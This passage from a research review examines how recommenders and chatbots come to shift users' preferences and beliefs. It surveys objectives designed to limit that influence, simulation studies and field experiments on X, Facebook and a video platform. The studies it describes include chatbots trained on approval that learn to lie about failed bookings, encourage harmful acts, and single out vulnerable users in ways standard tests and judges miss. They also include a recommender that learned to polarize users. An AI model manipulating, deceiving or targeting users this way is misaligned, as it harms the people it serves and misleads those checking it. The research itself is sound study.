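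Path-specific objectives are defined using a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. For a single decision, a system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. A path-specific objective excludes effects on the reward that pass through the person's preferences. To score a candidate action, the designer's model first predicts how those preferences would develop after some default action. It then predicts how the candidate action would affect everything else, and calculates the reward using the preferences predicted for the default action.

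In the earlier example, an ordinary feed could double Ann's click rate from 30% to 60% by giving her Ben's taste for politics. Under a path-specific objective, the feed gets credit only for the clicks Ann would have made with her default tastes. Her click rate with those tastes is still 30%, so the feed gains nothing by changing them.

The objective also doesn't penalize the system for changing the user's preferences. If recommendations that suit her present tastes happen to radicalize her, the system has no incentive to stop. The method is therefore safe only if preferences are also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare stable preferences to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people meet influences from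 many directions and can think for themselves. But they call proving stability an open challenge, and Carroll and colleagues argue that many real settings do not appear to be stable. The assumption fails in the clickbait example, where trust collapses even though the system isn't rewarded for destroying it.

To use the method, the designer also needs a default action, a forecast of how the system will behave later, and a causal model of how its actions change people and how those changes affect reward. Experiments can identify the necessary effects only one step ahead. Beyond that, what Ann has already watched affects both her tastes and everything else that determines the reward. The calculation has to use her actual viewing history for one of these effects and a different history for the other. No experiment can give a real person both histories, so the designer has to rely on the causal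 model.

### Staying near changes that seem safe

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues propose that designers list preference shifts they trust, called "safe shifts", and penalize a recommender for moving users away from them. This avoids having to define which shifts are bad. The researchers try two candidates for safe shifts. One is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is how her preferences would develop if she saw random recommendations, as a rough stand-in for a user who could survey all the available content and choose freely.

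The penalty works by asking how the user's safe preferences would score the items she actually picks. The model represents her preferences as a list of numbers, u, and each item as another list, x. The value of an item to her is their product, uᵀx. The distance from a safe shift is then

D = the expected sum over time of (uₜᵀxₜ − u_safe,ₜᵀxₜ),

where uₜ is what she prefers under the recommender and u_safe,ₜ what she would have preferred under the safe shift. If she now gives a video 8 points but her initial self would have given it 1, it adds 7 to the distance from her initial preferences.

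In training, the system maximizes a weighted sum of three scores for each item, based on her current, initial and "natural" preferences. With equal weights, a video that scores 8, 1 and 2 earns 11 points, while one that scores 6, 5 and 5 earns 16, so the system gives up some engagement for items that do well on all three scores. Combining the scores is a hedge, because each fails in a different way as an objective. Using initial preferences alone would encourage the system to keep her tastes static, and using current preferences alone would bring back the original incentive.

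To compute these scores, designers have to estimate preferences they can't observe. They train a model on records of which items users saw and which they chose, and have it infer preferences that would explain the choices. They then use the model to predict what users would come to prefer under an undeployed recommender. The method requires varied data from past recommenders and an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Designers can check the predicted choices against real ones, but not the preferences behind them. So far, Carroll and colleagues have tested the method only on simulated users.

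They acknowledge that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so the penalty will discourage some harmless or welcome changes. They also use "preferences" to mean what explains a person's choices in the moment, which may not capture her longer-term preferences. A recommender could stay close to someone's natural tastes in videos while gradually changing what she values.

### Asking people how they want to change

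Some people want a recommender to change their preferences. A listener may hope to acquire a taste for opera, and a system that kept her preferences on their natural course would not help her. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, therefore object to both path-specific objectives and safe shifts. They argue that knowing what caused a change doesn't reveal whether the person welcomes it. To find that out, a system has to learn her meta-preferences, or preferences about her own preferences.

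Someone with a guilty pleasure likes a thing and wishes she didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms and wishes to like them. People also care how their preferences change. Many would be glad to lose interest in sweets by learning to cook, but not by having an app exploit their fear of getting fat. Alice's first request, that her assistant refuse any unhealthy food she asks for later, is also a meta-preference. An assistant that considered only her appetite at dinner could not represent it.

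Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender should predict how an item would change the user and ask permission before showing it, somewhat as film ratings warn viewers. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let them correct it. Predicting the effect of a single recommendation would be hard even with good data. People might also tire of being asked for permission and agree to everything.

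One reason to rely on meta-preferences is that they are more stable than preferences. A fast-food restaurant can change what a person wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But a chronic illness can change that wish, and perhaps an AI system can too. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could aim to change a user's meta-preferences and then change her preferences with her permission. They say it is unknown how easily a recommender could do this.

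If a system needs consent before it can make a change that serves its objective, it has an incentive to obtain that consent. An assistant that soothes Alice's worries about her health may also remove her wish to be held to her diet. Designers could guard against this by recording her meta-preferences once and never updating them, but then those would be locked in instead, and she might have excellent reasons to release the assistant from its promise. Consulting her preferences about her meta-preferences only raises the same question about those preferences. Meta-preferences are valuable evidence about which changes a person welcomes, and they may be harder to change than appetites, but a system can still influence them.

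### Governing how preferences form

Since influence is unavoidable, Kanwal and Tran argue that developers should govern it. Their 2026 proposal, Constructive Alignment, treats the development of a person's preferences as something to keep within limits while a system tries to improve her well-being. The model tracks her beliefs separately from her preferences, and separates what the AI does from how designers present it, so that a change caused by a page layout need not be blamed on the algorithm. A policy has to satisfy five constraints:

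- **Inner coherence:** it must not create too much conflict between a person's momentary wants, goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back at the end, the person must not regret too much of what happened.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences must not move too far or too fast from a baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors that shape her preferences must not be expected to grow.
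- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences. Designers impose them, whereas Ashton and Franklin want systems to learn meta-preferences from each user. Reflective endorsement uses the person's final preferences, so on its own it would allow successful manipulation, just as final reward does. The limits on influence and factual error are meant to make such manipulation harder, but a slow change that involved no false beliefs could still satisfy all the constraints.

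The limit on influence is the most precise of the five. At each step, it measures the distance between the average preferences expected under the system and those expected under the baseline. Each distance can be at most δ_max, and their sum can be at most a budget, B. The budget restricts how much people change, but it counts a move towards kindness the same as an equal move towards cruelty. And because the formula compares averages, it could show no influence from a system that is equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes. Measuring the whole range of possible outcomes would fix this second problem.

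Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the budget and the ways of measuring distance, regret and conflict for others to settle. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right baseline for an educational system, and admit that no intervention is an inadequate baseline for someone already addicted. These choices determine what the framework would permit. For now, its practical contribution is to make designers state them openly.

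### Caution or influence

Kanwal and Tran criticize ParetoUD because inaction always satisfies it, so it would probably lead to inaction in many real situations. The results in Carroll and colleagues' own 2024 paper support this criticism. The paper works out the best policy for each objective in five examples: Bob, Derek, Charlie, the clickbait feed and Diana, whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Constrained real-time reward leads to inaction in all five, if honest news counts as inaction, and ParetoUD leads to it in all but Charlie's. Each of the other six objectives leads to influence that Carroll and colleagues consider undesirable in at least one example.

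The examples are simple and were chosen to expose failures, so they are little evidence of how often each objective would go wrong in practice. But the designer in these examples knows every version of a person's preferences and exactly how each action changes them, so better measurement would not remove the choice that Carroll and colleagues describe. Developers can either restrict a system to what is unambiguously good, which often means having it do nothing, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. Carroll and colleagues suggest reconsidering whether to build a system at all if doing nothing is its only unambiguously good option.

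## Simulated users and models trained on their feedback

Researchers have trained recommenders, and later chat assistants, on simulated users whose reactions they can specify, to see whether the systems learn to influence people like Bob.

### Recommenders with simulated readers

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built a toy news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and a small neural network predicts what the user will click and chooses the top article. By design, users always become more interested in a type of article after seeing it at the top, and they come back more often if they like what they see there.

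These readers drift under any recommender, so the experiment tested whether some training methods make them drift more. In the ordinary version, each network learned to predict the next click. In the other version, called population-based training, twenty networks learned side by side on separate copies of the site. Every ten steps, the procedure replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. This made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and a single type typically took over the site within a few hundred steps. A change in the mix can make a site more predictable without changing anyone's preferences, because the less predictable users stop coming.

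When Krueger and colleagues compared equally accurate networks, selection increased the drift only in those with accuracy above 60%. They suggest that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive, though they call their model of readers extremely crude.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a system that could plan. It learns by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward from each action in each situation. The system makes 30 recommendations to one simulated user and has data only on what it has shown her and what she clicked. Each of the five simulated users has separate probabilities of clicking on left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles, which start at 40%, 10% and 10% for the "strong left" user. The researchers made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's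 articles after seeing one from the other side, up to a limit of 75%, citing evidence that exposure to opposing views can polarize people.

With left-wing users, the system learned a three-phase strategy. For about the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, although the user rarely clicked on them. For the rest of the session, it showed left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it followed the same three phases with users it had not encountered in training. It didn't try to polarize the centrist user, on whom this would not have worked.

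The strategy did only slightly better than a crude rule that recommends ten articles at random and then sticks with whichever source has done best. This shows that a system can settle on a manipulative strategy when a less manipulative one would do about as well, and Kasirzadeh and Evans found that theirs did so each time they retrained it. About a third of the rule's random picks come from the other side, so it also polarizes partisan users by accident, and the comparison doesn't show how much the system gained from polarization itself.

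In their 2022 simulations, Carroll and colleagues represented a user's taste as a direction on a circle. All users started near 130 degrees and drifted towards tastes they expected the feed to satisfy, following an economic model in which people adopt convenient preferences. Users with tastes around 80 and 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a feed could get more engagement from them. The table shows how the users' choices scored under three sets of preferences. The last row adds the penalty for moving users away from "safe shifts".

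| System | By current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning raised engagement by 31% by driving users' tastes towards one spot, and what they chose had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The one-step system pushed users' tastes in the same direction, but less far. The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement was about 30% lower than with the planner, a loss a platform might be unwilling to accept.

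These figures depend on the designers knowing exactly how users change. When Carroll and colleagues estimated the effects from past behaviour instead, they still ranked the two planning systems correctly but underestimated the damage, putting the unpenalized planner's score by initial preferences at 1.28 when it was −0.08.

### A chatbot trained on approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed experiment of this kind on language models. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Another model wrote roughly 128,000 conversation openings across four settings. Language models also played the users, rating the chatbot's replies and, in two of the settings, writing follow-up messages.

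| Setting | The user's situation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Support for doing it | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, cast doubt on the trip or carry on as if nothing had failed |
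| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Going ahead and having a good experience | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In each round of training, the chatbot held conversations of one or two exchanges, and the researchers labelled the best-rated ones thumbs-up and the worst-rated ones thumbs-down. They used a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. The updated chatbot then held the next round of conversations. Its replies varied at random, and training reinforced the variations that users rated highly, without anyone instructing the chatbot to manipulate people.

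The original model had almost always behaved acceptably, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Llama model.

Most of this behaviour does not involve changing preferences. In the therapy setting, users already want to do the harmful thing, and the chatbot learns to approve. Lying about a ticket changes what the user believes, not what they want. The clearest attempts to change what someone wants are in the advice setting, where the chatbot steers undecided users towards smoking, and in the booking setting, where it asks whether a user really wants to visit New York in this weather. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that training on approval teaches models to game approval than that it teaches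 them to change what people want. Each conversation ends after at most two exchanges, so the experiment cannot show whether any change lasts.

### Targeting the vulnerable few

In the first therapy experiments, every simulated user gave high ratings to encouragement of harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues thought this unrealistic, so they divided the users into two groups. Users whose background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot still rewarded encouragement, while those whose descriptions implied independence rewarded sound advice.

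Even when only 2% of users were in the vulnerable group, the chatbot learned to encourage them while advising everyone else appropriately. In one demonstration, it received two messages that differed only in how they described the user's character, and it encouraged one user but not the other. The effect persisted when the descriptions distinguished the groups by something other than gullibility.

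If the chatbot had to treat everyone alike, feedback from the other 98% would steer it away from encouraging this small minority, since encouraging 100 users would please two and displease 98. But a chatbot that can tell the groups apart gets good ratings from both by encouraging only the two, so good feedback from most users does not protect the few. Anything that gives an assistant more information about its users, such as a memory of past conversations, could make the minority easier to pick out.

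Targeting also makes the harm harder to detect. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because the test questions contained no signs of a vulnerable user. When the researchers had a chatbot trained with 10% vulnerable users write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always described encouragement as good for the user, even when that required misreading the user's situation. The researchers caution that such written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its answer.

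### Remedies that partly worked

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training data into every round. Even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

They then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, act as a judge and remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried giving the judge a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, or a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. These methods often helped, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead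 learned to talk users out of travelling, which the judge was less likely to recognize as harmful.

In the therapy and politics settings, the judge caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Filters like this change which forms of manipulation are rewarded, but the forms they miss still get good ratings. A stronger judge would presumably miss fewer, though the chatbots under training are also improving.

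### Later experiments

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of twenty characters. Each character read two competing messages and picked one, and the models learned to imitate the messages the majority picked. In a variant, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

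El and Zou measured five kinds of harmful content and found increases in 18 of 20 comparisons with the original models, many from low starting points. In the variant with comments, Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of contests against those of its original version, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's posts also won more often, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more customers. Training for approval therefore tends to increase dishonesty in these simulations, but the added dishonesty doesn't always explain the gains in approval.

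Some of the gains carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This shows that the simulated customers shared some of real customers' tastes, but it doesn't show that people chose the new descriptions because they were misleading.

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a Llama model on ratings that 1,500 real people had given to chatbots' answers in 2023. Two years later, 530 of those people, without knowing which model was which, rated the trained versions 4 to 6 points higher out of 100 than the original. On a ten-point scale, an AI judge scored the trained versions 0.50 points higher for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for "relationship-seeking", which means acting as a friend rather than a tool. Among conversations of the same length, people gave higher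 ratings to the more sycophantic ones, though they valued specific, tailored answers more than flattery.

This is much milder than encouraging drug use, but it shows that ratings from ordinary people push a model in the direction that the simulations suggest. It doesn't show a system learning to change its raters, because people rated other models' answers and there was only one round of training. It also doesn't confirm targeting, because a version adapted to each person's own ratings scored only about 1.5 points higher than one trained on everyone's ratings together.

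### Training the raters to suit the algorithm

Developers can also influence feedback deliberately. Any method that learns from comparisons must assume something about how people make them. Suppose raters watch two short clips of a game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. One rater might prefer the clip in which the vehicle collects more points. Another might prefer the one in which it makes better decisions, even if those decisions have not yet earned points. If an algorithm assumes people judge the first way but they judge the second way, it will infer their preferences incorrectly.

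When people don't judge clips the way RLHF assumes, researchers usually try to improve the assumption. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) instead tested three ways to change how people judge: showing raters the relevant totals for each clip, training them to follow a particular rule, and rewording the question. The first two brought people's answers close to the intended rule. Rewording worked for only some combinations of rule and setting. In a follow-up, training people on one task and testing them on another failed for one of the rules, possibly because it tired them.

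The aim was to change the preferences people reported without changing what they cared about. That description is reasonable for a game with fixed points, but it would be harder to establish for questions about politics or health, where nobody can look up what a person really cares about. It also matters why developers want the change. If raters learn to express themselves in a way the algorithm can interpret, it can serve them better. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that even with a perfect model of how people choose, developers might want them to choose differently to make learning easier. This is a mild and open version of Russell's fear that feeds would make people more predictable.

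### How much carries over to real systems

All the simulated users responded to influence because researchers built them to. Krueger and colleagues made users' interest rise with every exposure, and Kasirzadeh and Evans made partisans more polarized when they read opposing articles. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a planning system would act on its incentive. Williams and colleagues call their advice setting unrealistic, because users who take up a harmful habit have a good experience and then rate the chatbot more highly. So none of these experiments can show how easily real people change.

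In these simulations, standard training methods found ways to get better feedback by influencing users, without anyone pointing them out. This is evidence that systems find such opportunities when they exist. The 2% result also means that this can happen even when only a few people are easy to influence, as long as the system can recognize them. Only records of real conversations can show how often people approve of harmful replies.

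Simulations are probably a better guide to average tastes than to individual ones. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants, and it reproduced the overall ranking of four models almost perfectly. But when it held its own conversations, it picked the same favourite as the real person only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. These results give more reason to trust the general drift towards flattery than the details of who would be targeted.

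A separate objection is that feeds may not optimize far enough ahead to learn strategies like polarizing someone first and profiting later. Platforms disclose little that would settle this. X's published formula scores a post by the reactions it is likely to get. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that recommenders had traditionally been short-sighted but that optimizing for long-term engagement was a growing trend. They cited published work on reinforcement learning by YouTube and Meta. Kasirzadeh and Evans point to Horizon, a general platform for reinforcement learning that Facebook described in 2018. Such publications show that companies use reinforcement learning, but not how much of what people see depends on it or how many steps ahead it optimizes.

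The objection is weaker for chatbots. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots that learned to manipulate users within one or two exchanges. When they tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. They expect better methods to make long-term manipulation more effective, but their results do not show this.

A feed could also acquire a far-sighted strategy without planning, if its developers keep whichever version gets the most engagement. Krueger and colleagues demonstrate this in a simple game. At each step, an agent can defect or cooperate. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now but raises it by one point at the next step, so always cooperating averages 0 points per step and always defecting averages −0.5. Agents trained to maximize only their score at the current step learned to defect. When the researchers added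 population-based training, with large populations and frequent selection, the agents often learned to cooperate. The procedure copied agents with high scores, and those tended to be agents benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

Platforms do something similar when they test two versions of a feed on different groups of users. Suppose one version gets 100 clicks per user every week, while another gets 98 in the first week but 103 by the fourth, because it has changed what people like. A test of the first week alone will favour the first version, while a test of the fourth week will favour the second. The winning version may do nothing but predict the next click, and its developers may never learn why it won.

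This selection is much weaker than in the experiments, where a procedure compared and copied networks every ten steps. A platform tests fewer versions and tests them more slowly, on users whose behaviour varies for many other reasons. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each learner between copies of its environment, so that it would not benefit from changes it had caused. This greatly reduced the problem in the simple game but made no significant difference on the toy news site, so regularly reshuffling test groups might not help a real platform either. In any case, selection can favour a version for changing people's tastes only if real feeds change those tastes enough to affect engagement.

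## Field experiments on recommendation feeds

Researchers can test whether a real feed changes people by randomly assigning some of its users to a different feed and later comparing the two groups. Random assignment is needed because people with particular views may choose particular feeds. Most of these experiments have measured political opinions, and their results at first seem to contradict each other.

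### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. In the other, an algorithm chose and ordered the posts and added some from accounts they did not follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks and answer a second survey. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

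Before the experiment, 3,759 of these people had used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 1,206 had used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced four groups.

| Result after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities, such as crime and immigration (average score out of 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
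| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Among people who began on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations to the right (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on people who began on the algorithmic feed.

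Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Democrats' views hardly moved. The shift came from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each feed. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the chronological feed to 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts rose by only one point. The feeds differed more in the types of accounts they showed. The share of posts from news organizations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3% and the share from entertainment accounts rose from 42.4% to 51.6%. Since the algorithm changed all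 of this at once, the experiment cannot show whether people moved to the right because they saw more conservative posts, more activists or less news.

### Why switching it off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues propose that people find accounts through the algorithm, follow them, and keep following them after the algorithm is turned off. They could check this for the 2,387 participants who shared their account names, but only 556 of these had started on the chronological feed. Among those 556, people who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts.

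The researchers also looked at what these people would see in a chronological feed, which shows only posts from followed accounts. It contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, so going back to it would not have brought back the mix of posts they used to see. The same may have been true of people who had used the algorithm for years before the researchers switched it off.

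Nature Asia's press release *Social sciences* (2026) goes further and says the effects persist even after users return to a chronological feed. But the researchers did not switch anyone to the algorithmic feed and then back. They observed that the accounts people followed had changed in a way that would outlast the algorithm, and inferred that the changes in opinion would last too.

The comparisons of turning the algorithm on and turning it off also involve different people. Those on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it, and they were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could lead people both to choose a chronological feed and to react more strongly to an algorithmic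 one.

The difference in group size cannot explain the asymmetry. The effect of switching on is less certain because that group was smaller, but the comparison for switching off, which found no clear effect, had three times as many people. Its estimate was 0.02 standard deviations, with a calculated margin of error of about 0.04 either way. If switching off had moved people 0.12 to the left, the experiment would almost certainly have detected it.

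The table gives some further support to the proposed mechanism. After seven weeks, people new to the algorithm answered much like people who had been using it all along, as one would expect if the algorithm changes users mostly early on. But the two groups differ in other ways, so the match could be partly coincidence. A better test would switch users of the chronological feed to the algorithm for seven weeks, then back for another seven, and survey them after each stage.

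### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Earlier experiments had suggested that feed algorithms do not affect political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran several large experiments together. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting users of both platforms to a chronological feed for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms, and what they saw changed considerably. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, uncivil content fell by almost half and content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Yet the users' affective polarization, polarization over issues and political knowledge did not change significantly.

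A second experiment tested the popular idea that feeds polarize people by surrounding them with others who agree. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) changed the feeds of 23,377 users for three months, reducing the share of posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from 53.7% to 36.2%. None of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The shift on X was that size, so they would have detected a similar one here. In a third experiment, which Iyer also describes, removing reshared posts from people's feeds did not significantly change polarization either.

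Meta's involvement is a reason for some caution. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. But Iyer quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, as saying that Meta set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. Wagner still called the studies rigorous.

A more important limitation is that all three experiments took something away from people who were already using the platform. Nyhan and colleagues say their design cannot capture the effects of earlier use. They reduced like-minded content for ethical reasons, and warn that increasing it might have had a larger effect. The results on X give this warning more weight. If years of exposure had been hiding an effect, the effect might have depended on how long people had been on Facebook, but Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that it did. This is weak evidence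 against earlier exposure hiding an effect, because the X users changed whom they followed within weeks, and even a fairly recent member of Facebook has had time to do the same.

If followed accounts sustain the effect, leaving a platform should do more than switching off its algorithm, because it also removes those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite two experiments that roughly fit this prediction. In 2018, deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. In 2020, deactivation lowered Trump's margin in reported votes, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

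### Moving hostile posts up and down

A later experiment on X changed only how prominently hostile political posts appeared in the feed. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) wrote a browser extension that intercepted the algorithmic feed and reordered it within about three seconds. A language model checked each political post for eight themes, such as animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four themes counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

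The researchers ran two experiments in parallel in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 people in total. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added extra ones to other people's feeds for a week. Control groups kept their usual feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). By the end, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 points colder than theirs. Both confidence intervals come close to zero. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so probably few gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

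Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of the rise in hostility between American parties. The comparison conveys the size of the change but could mislead about its importance, because the national rise built up over years and has lasted, whereas the final survey came the day after the experiment ended. Participants' anger and sadness also changed by 4 to 5 points out of 100 while they were scrolling, but these effects had disappeared by the final survey. The change in their feelings about the other party might have faded within another week or two.

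### How all these results can be true

These experiments changed very different amounts of political material. About half of all posts were political in the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded, compared with about 7% for the typical Facebook user in 2020. The researchers defined "political" differently, but the gap is too wide for definitions to explain. Removing a third of like-minded posts on Facebook therefore mostly removed nonpolitical posts.

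The same goes for hostility. Only about 3% of what Facebook users saw counted as uncivil, so halving it removed one or two posts in every hundred. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly ten in every hundred, and chose them for the qualities most likely to affect feelings about the other party. Switching between whole feeds is less targeted because it changes news, jokes and politics together. Unsurprisingly, it did not change those feelings, but it did shift opinions on particular topics discussed by the accounts the algorithm favoured.

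Changing what people look at is also much easier than changing what they think of it. In *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025), 585 people browsed screenshots of a Reddit feed that showed the same ten posts in different orders. Moving a post from the top to the lower half cut the odds of someone choosing to read it by about 40%, though participants rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices. They judged the post just as relevant, trustworthy and well made wherever it appeared. A feed can therefore redirect attention on a large scale without immediately affecting judgement. Opinions may change only if the redirected attention continues for weeks, as it can when people follow new accounts.

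### A sleep reminder that kept people watching

The experiment with the longest follow-up measured habits. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which resembles TikTok. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform encouraged users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips of under thirty seconds reminding viewers that it was late. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender slightly boosted these clips for a randomly chosen tenth of users, and stopped the boost for each user once they had been shown one.

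The campaign backfired. In a sample of 200,000 users, those assigned to the boost used the app 14.75% more at night than the control group, and 2.18% more overall. The rise in total use lasted about six weeks after the campaign. Night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week, long after the boost had ended. Only about 18% of the assigned users received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. This implies that one short clip nearly doubled late-night use among the people who saw it because of the boost.

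Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users, and so had little evidence that they liked them. When the campaign put the clips in their feeds, users responded, and the system updated its estimate of their tastes. In the following eight weeks it recommended more of the kinds of video that celebrity fans also tend to watch. The share of videos about games rose by about 4% relative to the control group, while the share about books fell by about 2%. Time spent on live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not apply to, stayed the same, which counts against the idea that the celebrities had simply made people fonder of the app.

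Parts of this explanation are weakly supported. Celebrity videos gained less than 1% in the weeks after the campaign, much less than games did. The theory also predicts the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos, but the differences Luo and colleagues report between these users and others are too small to distinguish from chance. They also concede that they cannot fully rule out stronger attachment to the platform as an alternative explanation.

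If they are right, people's behaviour changed for two months while their tastes stayed the same, because the system got better at finding what already appealed to them. Viewing records alone cannot confirm this. Views of games videos would rise whether the recommender had discovered a taste for them or created one. A taste the system discovered in May could also be stronger by July because of what it has shown since.

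The experiment suggests that influence can persist outside a person's mind. On X, it can persist in the list of accounts someone follows, and on the video platform, in the recommender's estimate of their tastes. This influence is easier to undo than a change in values, at least in principle, because a user can unfollow accounts and a platform can reset its estimates. But the user first has to notice that something has changed, and most of Piccardi and colleagues' participants did not.

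### Opinions, values and time

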